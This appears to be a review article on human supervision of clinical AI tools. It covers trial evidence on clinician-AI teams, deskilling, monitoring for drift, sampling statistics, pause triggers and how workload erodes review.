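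Omissions are probably the hardest of these errors to catch. A doctor may well notice if a draft includes a cough her patient never reported, but if it leaves out chest pain he did report, she has to remember it herself. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. More than 80% of the potentially severe errors were omissions, in which the AI failed to recommend something the patient needed.

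Doctors do not always copy what AI gives them. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers compared specialists' notes written with and without the chatbot's involvement and could hardly tell them apart. That is good evidence against copying, although specialists who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

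### Trials in which AI helped

The best evidence for AI and clinicians working together comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and had 44% less reading to do.

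Screening that finds more cancers could be finding harmless ones, or still missing others. The investigators therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include those that readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so AI-supported reading was at least not meaningfully worse. The investigators did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and they tested one AI system in one country.

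AI has also helped doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopy. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marked suspicious spots on the live video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and nobody has shown in these trials that finding them prevents cancer.

Sánchez suggests that these successes came from how easily doctors can check a mark on an image. The mark points to one place, which a doctor can judge within seconds, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. This explanation is plausible and fits the claim in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify, but none of the trials tested it directly.

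Results from ordinary primary care are less clear. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language model. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The model read their notes as they typed and showed advice with a green, yellow or red signal.

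Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data were consistent with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Expert reviewers rated the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better and found no sign that the AI had harmed anyone.

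### Good advice that clinicians ignore

Clinicians also reject advice that would have helped, although automation bias gets most of the attention. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had shown a red signal and rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of the decisions unjustified.

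Those figures give a rough lower limit on how often clinicians wrongly resisted advice. At most 195 of the unjustified decisions were cases of full compliance, and at most 82 involved advice that was unsafe or merely neutral. That leaves at least 439 cases in which a clinician did not fully follow safe advice and had no good reason not to.

According to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI did better than 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy, but having access to it did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight.

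Written cases show the same gap. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnoses. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Wu and colleagues found that the gap persists with more recent models. They gave 101 US physicians specialist-level questions, and access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but the plans still scored below those of several AI systems working alone. The physicians often left out the AI's good suggestions. Plans that included all of them would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the AI's.

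*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same among 250 Chinese physicians who wrote treatment plans for complicated lung cancers. Their plans scored 53.4 out of 100 without help, 61.1 with a reference search and 66.3 with an AI system. The AI's own plans scored another 19 points higher. Several of the paper's authors work for the company behind the system, and experts graded the plans by how many requirements they covered rather than by patient outcomes.

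### Better than the AI, or no worse than the doctor

Whether these results count as successful supervision depends on the standard, and Schlicker and colleagues propose two. Supervision could count as successful if the clinician and AI together do better than the AI alone, which is roughly a test of whether the reviewer is worth having. It could also count as successful if they do no worse than the clinician unaided, which is roughly a test of whether the AI is worth having.

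In the heart-sound experiment, participants working with the AI never outperformed both the AI alone and people working unaided. When the AI was 90% reliable, they scored about 81%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In the later blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than people working unaided. Beating the AI can mean very little, because in the last block it was always wrong and random guessing would have beaten it.

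In the 736 decisions that Chanda and colleagues report, physicians were right in 521 (70.8%) on their own and in 608 (82.6%) after seeing the AI's answer. The AI alone was right in 644 (87.5%). The physicians were therefore more accurate with the AI than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. With the final say, they gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right.

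Now let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, and suppose that physicians always react as these did. They rescue 33.7% of the AI's errors and spoil 10.4% of its correct answers, so the pair beats the AI alone when

0.337 × *e* > 0.104 × (1 − *e*), or *e* above about 24%.

Compared with working alone, the physicians gained 16.1 percentage points when the advice was right and lost 18.5 when it was wrong. The pair therefore beats the unaided physician when

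0.161 × (1 − *e*) > 0.185 × *e*, or *e* below about 47%.

On these figures, a doctor and an AI together outperform both the doctor alone and the AI alone only if the AI is wrong between 24% and 47% of the time, and few hospitals would buy an AI that inaccurate. These limits are rough, because they come from multiple-choice questions in one specialty and doctors might react differently to a worse tool. The heart-sound participants already fell below the unaided level when the AI was wrong 40% of the time. The general pattern is still hard to avoid, because as an AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more right answers they could wrongly change, so they have to become more selective about when they overrule it.

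Here is how some of the other results compare:

| Task and measure | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than clinicians alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult written diagnoses, median score | 74% | 92% | 76% | No | Yes |
| Lung cancer plans, score out of 100 | 53.4 | About 85 | 66.3 | No | Yes |
| Breast screening, cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | Not tested | 6.4 | Unknown | Yes |
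| Colonoscopy, patients with an adenoma found | 40.4% | Not tested | 54.8% | Unknown | Yes |
| Kenyan primary care, treatment failures | 2.0% | Not tested | 2.2% | Unknown | No clear difference |

The trials with real patients meet the second standard or come close to it, but they had no group in which AI worked alone. The studies that tested AI alone used written cases, where the AI gets all the relevant facts already organized and nobody has to examine a patient. Even taken together, these results don't show that breast screening would go better without radiologists.

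Meta-analyses support this reading. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently beat the model alone. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that the pair rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered many fields besides medicine, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and tended to do better only where people alone outperformed the AI.

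The argument for having a person approve every output assumes that reviewers catch more errors than they introduce. That assumption now looks false for accurate AI on written diagnostic questions. Error counts alone do not quite settle the matter, though, because correcting 31 answers could matter more than introducing errors into 67 others if the 31 patients had melanoma and the 67 had mild eczema.

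### Making the clinician judge first

The evidence for hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has committed to one is weaker than this remedy's wide appeal suggests. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians judge first or in parallel with the AI, but they were writing a month before the heart-sound results came out. The remedy failed in that experiment. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, and still gave up correct answers. In the analysis of 52 studies, clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output at the same time.

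The order in which the physician and the AI give their opinions can also affect the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which a language model gave its opinion either before or after the physician. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but neither reliably beat the AI alone. Amoei and colleagues report that in a sample of 58 cases from the trial, the model's answer included all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore also has to keep the clinician's answer from the AI.

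Schlicker and colleagues think that asking clinicians for a first judgement may still help them keep their skills, though it takes some time. It also leaves a record of what clinicians would have done alone. A hospital needs that record to tell whether the AI is helping them or making them worse.

### Losing the ability to check

The main evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

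van Zyl calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can lower unaided performance. Sánchez is more cautious and treats it as an early signal, which seems right. Nobody randomised the doctors, the periods were short, and the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have differed from those in the earlier one. Even if the effect is real, doctors might recover quickly once they work without AI again.

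Even if the fall is real and lasting, patients could still be better off overall with AI used in nearly all colonoscopies, because the gain with AI in the randomised trial was larger than this loss. The loss would affect patients whose doctor worked without AI, for example during an outage or because the patient was outside the scope of use. Doctors would also become worse at catching what the AI missed, which the hospital relies on them to do.

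### Errors that no single case reveals

Reviewers are best at catching errors they can check easily, such as the AI's mark on a harmless fold of tissue or an answer that its sources plainly don't support. They are much worse at catching plausible errors and omissions. Changes in the AI's error rate are even harder to catch because they aren't visible in any single output.

If a tool's error rate doubles from 4% to 8%, a radiologist who checks 50 of its outputs a month should expect four errors a month instead of two. But even if the rate hadn't changed, she would see four or more by chance in about one month in seven, assuming she recognises every error. A hospital that pools 2,000 outputs would see errors rise from 80 to 160, which would almost never happen by chance, so monitoring across cases is a better way to detect the change.

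Epic's sepsis model shows how long such a problem can go unnoticed. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before independent researchers tested it. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time.

Reviewers can't detect a badly chosen target from accuracy figures, as with the triage tool that learned from biased admissions. Sánchez describes a real case, in which Obermeyer and colleagues audited software that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, predicting illness directly raised the share of Black patients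 among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Finally, a clinician and an AI can both be wrong about the same case. Amoei and colleagues argue that a second reader helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. In Chanda and colleagues' data, the physician's first answer and the AI's were both wrong in 44 of the 736 decisions. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened about 27 times. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and a hospital will find these shared errors only when something later contradicts both, such as a biopsy or a patient who comes back sicker.

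## Arranging supervision and deciding when to stop

A hospital has to help its reviewers catch the errors they can and arrange other checks for the rest.

*Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a 2026 Duke Health commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, argues that human judgement protects patients only when the reviewer has knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. A hospital can write in a policy that its reviewers have all four even when they don't, so it should test each one.

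### Testing the four conditions

Reviewers need to know what a tool looks for, which patients it is unsuitable for and how it usually fails. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) reports on 40 interviews from 2019 to 2021 with people who develop, use, manage or regulate medical AI in England. One regulator pointed out that an imaging tool might recognise a hundred abnormalities without being able to recognise "normal". A doctor who doesn't know this may take "nothing found" to mean that the scan is clear.

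Performance figures alone don't give reviewers this knowledge. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output in their own work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance measures. For the head-scan tool, half a page might be enough to explain that about one flag in five is a real bleed, that the bleeds it misses are small, and that nobody has tested it on patients who have just had brain surgery. The hospital can check whether reviewers have understood this by showing them ten old cases, including some the tool got wrong, and asking which outputs they would distrust. A training certificate is much weaker evidence, since 20 hours of training did not stop the physicians in Pakistan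 from following wrong advice.

A hospital can mostly calculate whether reviewers have enough time. If a nurse has to approve 120 AI-drafted replies a day and a careful check takes two minutes, she needs four hours. If her rota gives her 90 minutes, she has 45 seconds for each reply. The hospital can measure how long a careful check takes by timing a colleague who checks twenty replies properly, then compare that with how long the nurse keeps each draft open. Yu describes this condition as "cognitive space", which is a useful reminder that phone calls during those 90 minutes leave less time for review.

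A clinician has authority over an AI system if they can reject its output without asking permission or suffering for it. The clinicians Mingels and Penders studied reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors. A manager can test whether clinicians have this authority by checking what happened after each of the last twenty rejections. The authority is mostly nominal if every rejection led to a phone call from a supervisor, or if rejecting an output requires a written explanation while accepting it takes a single click.

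A clinician may have the authority to stop a tool but no means to do so, for instance because only the vendor can switch it off and the vendor's helpline is closed overnight. The best test is an unannounced drill at three in the morning, in which a tester asks the night staff to stop the tool and times how long it takes until its output no longer reaches patients. If the tool is an agent that orders drugs, the tester also has to check whether stopping it cancels the orders already in the queue.

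The four conditions may be incomplete, because they leave out motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a parallel list from Sterz and colleagues, in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control (not being exhausted, for example) and "fitting intentions", meaning the motivation to do the job properly. Motivation matters because checking is dull work. Faas and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make or concentrating on borderline answers. The task was grading, not medicine, but a radiologist asked to confirm hundreds of normal films would probably be frustrated too.

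### Supervising the supervisors

Macrae uses the term "supervisory degradation" for when an organisation does not adequately support and check the work of supervising automated systems. By this definition the fault lies with the organisation, so a hospital that finds a careless reviewer should also ask who trained her, how many outputs she had to review that day and whether anyone was checking her work. One of Macrae's interviewees distinguished using a device from supervising a system, and suggested a new job, the "AI nurse", for supervising. A separate job may be excessive for a tool that writes notes, but it makes sense for a ward where several AI agents act at once.

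Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, describe the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco. The pilots relied on an automatic system to control their speed and did not realise that they had set it up wrongly, so the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. Ong and colleagues, who include members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, draw several lessons for hospitals:

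- Doctors should regularly work without AI, as pilots are encouraged to fly by hand when conditions are easy. The results also give the hospital a baseline for measuring deskilling.
- Training should include simulated cases in which the AI fails. European rules require airline pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years.
- Where AI has become routine, hospitals should sometimes switch it off without warning to see whether staff can manage.
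- A clinician who no longer understands what the system is doing should reduce the automation step by step, or disengage it, until she does.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that patients vary much more than aircraft do and that aviation has stronger central institutions. Patients may also lose out when doctors work without AI, while passengers mostly lose nothing when pilots fly by hand in good weather. If software helps doctors find more adenomas, for example, patients may miss that benefit when their doctor practises without it. For scans, the hospital can avoid most of the loss by running the AI after the doctor has finished, while there is still time to correct the report. Colonoscopy doesn't allow this second look, so simulators and recorded videos are a better way to practise.

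EU law will require some of this support. Article 26 of the AI Act requires hospitals to give oversight of a high-risk system to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as Dennstädt and colleagues quote it. Time presumably comes under "support", but the article sets no minimum. A hospital must suspend use of a system and inform the manufacturer and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

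Article 14 deals mainly with the product. Shojaei and colleagues explain that the means of oversight, such as pause and override controls, must be designed into the system and proportionate to its risk. In their prostate MRI example, a user who sees a poor image, or an output that doesn't fit the scan, should send the case to a radiologist and record why. The EU's medical device regulation has no specific human oversight requirement, so until the postponed duties take effect, a European hospital that wants these controls has to ask for them in its contract.

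### What each kind of review finds

Suppose the chest X-ray tool from the earlier example examines 10,000 films a month at setting A and clears 5,710 of them, including ten that are abnormal. Suppose also that a radiologist takes a minute to read a film and recognises 80% of the abnormalities the tool missed, and that five of the ten misses are among the 300 cleared films with the tool's lowest confidence scores.

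| Arrangement | Work in this example | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every cleared film | 95 hours a month | About eight of the ten misses | Patterns across patients, and errors the radiologist shares with the tool |
| Review of a random sample of 500 | 8 hours a month | The overall error rate, but on average less than one of the ten misses | Most individual errors, and failures in small groups of patients |
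| Review of the 300 flagged as least certain | 5 hours a month | About four of the ten misses | Errors the tool makes with high confidence |
| Central monitoring of the data | A few hours a month after set-up | Sudden changes, and differences between sites or patient groups | Errors that leave no trace in the data |
| Outside audit | Perhaps several weeks, once a year | A badly chosen target or threshold, and assumptions that everyone inside shares | Anything that starts after the auditors leave |

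Reviewing flagged films is the fastest way to find errors in this example, taking a little over an hour per error, compared with about 12 hours under full review. Relying on it alone would be a mistake, though. A technology developer told Macrae that neural networks, the kind of model behind most image-reading tools, can be highly confident and wrong. The random sample finds few errors, but it is the only quick way to estimate how many of these confident errors there are. Reviewing both the flagged films and the sample takes 13 hours a month.

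Reading every cleared film would defeat the purpose of letting the tool clear films. Full review makes more sense for a new system with few users, or where one bad output could be disastrous. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) gives two examples. A physician must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot run by the company Alan Health, within 15 minutes. Staff monitor every response from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact the patient if a response is inappropriate or the patient seems to be in immediate danger.

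Having clinicians review every message becomes hard to sustain as use grows. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations, warns that this is impractical and that tired reviewers make errors. It also warns that reviewing conversations only when someone thinks to is likely to miss important kinds of failure. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends matching the review to the risk, so that administrative tasks might need only an audit afterwards.

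Outside auditors are expensive, and most hospitals will not hire them often. Still, independent researchers were the ones who showed how poorly Epic's sepsis model performed and that other software was using past spending as a stand-in for illness, even though insiders had the data in both cases.

### How much a clean sample proves

Committees often hear that someone checked 100 of a tool's cases and found nothing wrong. Even if the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no errors.

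Reviewers also have to recognise the error. If they recognise half of all errors, the chance that any one case leads to a detected error falls to 0.5%, and the chance of finding at least one in the sample is

1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 39%.

So a tool that harms one patient in a hundred would pass this check about six times in ten.

If reviewers find no errors in a sample, the true error rate is below roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, with 95% confidence. For 250 cases, that limit is about 1.2%. A tool with a higher error rate would produce a sample with no errors less than 5% of the time. If reviewers recognise only half the errors, the limit doubles to about 2.4%.

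A hospital can use the same rule to estimate how much work it will take to support a claim. According to the safety case for the X-ray tool, no more than one in 500 cleared films (0.2%) is abnormal. To support that claim, reviewers would have to read about 1,500 cleared films without finding an abnormality, which would take 25 hours. They would need to read more if they overlook some abnormalities.

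Small groups of patients need samples of their own. If 12 of the 250 patients are over 85 and the tool makes no errors on them, its error rate for that age group could still be as high as 22%. The hospital would have to pick extra films from patients over 85.

### Giving people their roles

Five parties have to share this work:

| Who | Main tasks | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Judges the output for the patient at hand and records disagreements | A single output |
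| AI committee | Sets the scope of use, threshold and triggers for pausing, and approves updates and restarts | The tool, permanently |
| Monitoring team | Draws the samples, watches the data and investigates incidents | Use on a group of patients, when a trigger is met |
| Vendor | States the tool's limits, announces and tests updates, and repairs faults | A faulty version, at every hospital |
| Duty lead | Decides at any hour whether a problem is urgent | The whole tool, at once |

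Most published schemes arrange supervision in broadly the same way. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes hospitals responsible for local evaluation, monitoring and incident response, because an endoscopist alone cannot inspect the training data or detect drift. Gaube and colleagues would give senior radiologists and safety staff the authority to change a tool's scope, suspend it or demand retraining. Liu and Liu want the hospital to specify who reviews each decision, when they review it, what information and authority they have, and how they record the review.

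The duty lead is the role most likely to be missing. The named owner, such as the head of chest radiology, is a poor substitute because she may be off duty and probably argued for buying the tool. The person on duty should be able to suspend the tool without her agreement. Restarting it should be harder and require approval from the committee, or at least from someone who has seen the evidence that the fault is gone.

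Someone also has to talk to patients. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) proposes a scheme that includes incident investigation, communication with patients and a route to redress, and notes that the law does not already impose every duty in it. If the X-ray tool has been clearing abnormal films for three weeks, stopping it helps only future patients. The monitoring team also has to find the films cleared in those weeks, have radiologists reread them and call back the patients who need treatment. At 5,710 films a month, that is about 4,000 films. More frequent checks would also reduce the number that need rereading.

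### Watching for drift

Monitoring teams often learn the true diagnosis months later or never, so they need earlier signs.

The tool's inputs and outputs are the easiest things to monitor. The X-ray tool normally clears 57% of about 2,500 films a week, and chance alone should seldom move that share by more than two percentage points. If the share rises to 63% in the week after the hospital installs a new X-ray machine, the team can tell that something has changed without knowing any patient's diagnosis. The team does not yet know whether the tool is worse, since the hospital might have begun seeing healthier patients, but it has good reason to read a larger sample of films.

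Supervision and the decision to stop both depend on records. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform that logs each input and output, the time, the model version and what the clinician did. Clinicians can mark agreement or disagreement, and a negative rating opens a short list of reasons. Gaube and colleagues warn that logs can be incomplete. The team also needs separate figures for each site, since a steady overall figure of 57% might hide a rise at one site and a fall at another.

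Overrides are another early sign. In Pulse+IT, Dr Luckraj, former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, calls feedback from overrides one of the most valuable ways her service governed its AI triage. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found only four studies that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. That range is too wide to serve as a standard, so each hospital needs its own baseline. A rise in overrides suggests that the tool has got worse, while a fall could mean either that the tool has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking. Mixing a few test cases with known errors in with the real ones, where they can't affect a patient, would help to tell which.

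### Triggers for a pause

Before the tool goes live, the committee should set the thresholds that will trigger action, while nobody has a reason to explain away poor results. Research offers little guidance on where to set them. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists the question of which measures should trigger action among those that future studies need to answer.

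A hospital can work out reasonable numbers itself. Suppose it reads a random 500 of the X-ray tool's cleared films each month and accepts an error rate of 0.2%, so it expects one abnormal film. It could act when it finds three, or wait for four:

| Chance of reaching the trigger in a month | Three abnormal films | Four abnormal films |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate still 0.2% (false alarm) | 8% | 2% |
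| Error rate doubled to 0.4% | 32% | 14% |
| Error rate up to 1% | 88% | 74% |

These figures assume that the radiologists recognise every abnormal film in the sample. A threshold of three would cause about one false alarm a year. A threshold of four would cause one about every four years, but the hospital would usually take months to notice a doubling. The hospital can use both thresholds. If the count reaches three, radiologists read another 1,000 films within a week. If it reaches four, the tool stops clearing films alone and only advises until the committee has met.

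Some events should lead to a pause without any counting:

- The tool may have contributed to a death or serious injury.
- It acts outside its scope of use, for example by clearing a child's film.
- The vendor has changed the version without approval.
- The logs have stopped, or nobody has read the monthly sample, so the hospital no longer knows how the tool is performing.

Managers will like the last trigger least, because it applies even though the tool may be working perfectly. The tool's permission to act alone depended on the monitoring, so it makes little sense to keep that permission after the monitoring has ended.

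Pausing over a false alarm can also hurt patients if the tool misses fewer cancers than the radiologists who would replace it, or if other scans have to wait while they read its films. The hospital should therefore have options between full operation and shutdown, such as excluding one group of patients, returning the tool to an advisory role, or having radiologists read everything while the tool runs silently. A fault that affects only films from one machine is a reason to stop using the tool for that machine alone.

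Faults serious enough for a recall are fairly common early in a product's life. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can mean correcting a device or removing it from the market. The timing of these recalls is a good reason to check larger samples in a tool's first year.

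Permanent withdrawal also needs a rule, or a bad tool can be paused and reinstated repeatedly. The committee might decide that a second pause for the same fault within a year ends permission to use the tool, and that the tool can return only after being reviewed as a new purchase.

### Working without the tool

The person on duty will hesitate to stop a tool if nobody knows what happens next. Without the X-ray tool, radiologists would have another 190 films to read each day, or a little over three hours' work. The fallback plan has to specify who will read them, which to read first and which other work can wait.

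Macrae's interviewees worried about hospitals redesigning their care around AI. If a clinic gives patients their scan results while they are still in the room, it may no longer have the appointments, letters or staff to handle results that take weeks. A technical failure or the vendor's collapse would then disrupt every later step, and the hospital could not simply switch to another company's product. Macrae calls this a failure cascade. Hospitals can reduce the danger by keeping some of the old process and rehearsing it, for example by working without the tool for one planned afternoon every few months.

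### Updates

An update can improve a tool on average and still make it worse for some patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* calls for validating the tool again after any material update and having a rollback plan. In practice, the contract has to require the vendor to announce and explain changes and to keep the previous version available.

The hospital can then run the new version in silent mode, in which it processes real cases but nobody sees or acts on its outputs. Suppose the old and new versions both assess 5,000 films and disagree on 150. Radiologists can learn which version makes fewer errors by reading only those 150, which takes two and a half hours, because on the other films the versions are either both right or both wrong. This comparison doesn't detect errors the two versions share, so the hospital has to continue the random samples.

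Chatbots and agents are harder to keep unchanged, since their makers may replace the underlying model, and a small change in its instructions can alter many answers. A hospital that cannot lock the version can rerun the same few hundred test questions every night. If it cannot do that either, it should not let the system act alone.

### What hospitals do now

Few hospitals seem to have most of this in place, though the evidence is patchy and partly old. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports a survey in which about a quarter of hospitals were using FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Adoption has grown a great deal since then, and monitoring may have too.

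*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), by a doctor who writes about health AI, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. None of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, although nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing. The article does not name the review, so readers can't easily check it. The headline also doesn't follow from the finding, because 12 studies are weak evidence about thousands of hospitals, and a study that ends soon after launch is unlikely to describe later supervision.

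However, the finding fits with other work. Evans (2026) found that none of the published frameworks for developing and evaluating clinical decision software suggested involving health professionals in monitoring it once it was on the market. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on monitoring methods as sparse and varied, so even a hospital that wants to monitor its AI has few tested methods to copy.

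According to *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, researchers found three patterns among US academic medical centers. Some had explicit and thorough procedures for evaluating AI. Others were adapting their existing rules for patient record software. In the rest, one person decided which models to use, without consistent requirements for evaluating them. That person may judge well, but the arrangement lasts only as long as they stay in the job.

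*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a hospital that supervises an AI agent inside its patient record system through controlled experiments, scoring against set criteria, live feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and cost tracking. The paper presents this as evidence that continuous supervision is feasible, but notes that such implementations remain rare. It also points out that hospitals often don't measure the quality of the notes that note-writing tools produce. One monitoring project covering 8,527 visits, for example, recorded documentation time and clinician burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

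## Keeping supervision real under workload, deadlines and targets

A hospital can arrange supervision well and still lose it within months, because the time set aside for checking is easily used for other work. This can happen without anyone deciding to stop reviewing, as managers add cases and reviewers speed up but continue to issue approvals as before.

### How review time disappears

Suppose a pharmacist prepares the medication lists that patients take home from hospital. For each list, she spends about three minutes reading the patient's record and deciding what to include, and another three writing the list, so 60 lists take six hours. The hospital then buys an AI system that drafts the lists. She still reads the record to check the draft, but she no longer writes the list, so each one takes three minutes.

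For a few weeks she finishes in half the time. Then her manager gives her another building's patients, and 120 lists at three minutes each fill the same six hours. So far this is a gain, since twice as many patients get the same amount of checking. But nobody has written down that three minutes is the minimum. When a colleague leaves and the hospital doesn't replace him, she gets 150 lists, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each.

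She probably can't read every record in 20% less time, so she is more likely to check most lists properly and skim the rest. If a skim takes half a minute, six hours are enough for 114 proper checks and 36 skims. Suppose 4% of the draft lists contain a serious error, and that a proper check catches 80% of the errors and a skim only 20%. Raising the workload by a quarter, from 120 lists a day to 150, would then roughly double the number of wrong lists that reach patients, from about one a day to about two.

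Deadlines make this worse. If the hospital wants patients discharged by noon and 60 of the lists arrive between ten and twelve, she has two minutes for each of those, even if her average for the day is longer. Researchers with a submission date face the same pressure.

There is some evidence, mostly indirect, that employers fill the time AI saves with more work. Atiku and colleagues analysed 64 Reddit threads, mainly from nursing communities, and concluded that employers may raise workloads because they expect AI to save time, while the checking still has to be done. Anonymous posts are weak evidence, and the posts that linked higher workloads to AI came from only two threads and were predictions.

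van Voorst (2024), in *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, draws on discussions with 121 doctors and nurses and 35 ethicists and software engineers, and on fieldwork in hospitals in six countries. She writes that people often expect staff to work faster once they have AI, and that this expectation can take away the time they need to check it. She also cites research in which new technology gave staff extra work, such as filling in digital forms and checking false alarms. Her clearest example of review giving way comes from outside medicine. Judges who were supposed to read each case file and compare their own conclusion with an AI's recommendation often followed the recommendation without reading the file, because they were short of time. The commentary does not count how many of her participants reported each problem, so it is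 better evidence that these pressures exist than of how common they are.

### Why agreeing is easier

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a tissue sample. She may also be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the lump turns out to be cancer.

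The patient therefore suffers most of the harm when a doctor wrongly agrees with the AI, while much of the burden of disagreeing falls on the doctor. The doctor's fear of overruling it is reasonable, since mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed more harshly if the radiologist had rejected a correct AI flag than if the radiologist had worked without AI.

Disagreeing also takes time away from other patients. Suppose the pharmacist with 150 lists objects to ten of them, and each objection takes ten minutes because she has to phone a doctor and write an explanation. That uses 100 minutes and leaves less than two minutes for each of the other 140 lists. A conscientious reviewer who sees this may approve a doubtful list to save time for those still waiting.

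Targets add to the pressure to agree with the AI. Agreeing is usually the fastest way to meet a speed target, even if the target isn't about the AI. A target for agreement is worse, because the reviewer is useful only when she disagrees with a wrong output. If her manager expects her to match the system 98% of the time, she can object to only three of her 150 lists, however many are wrong.

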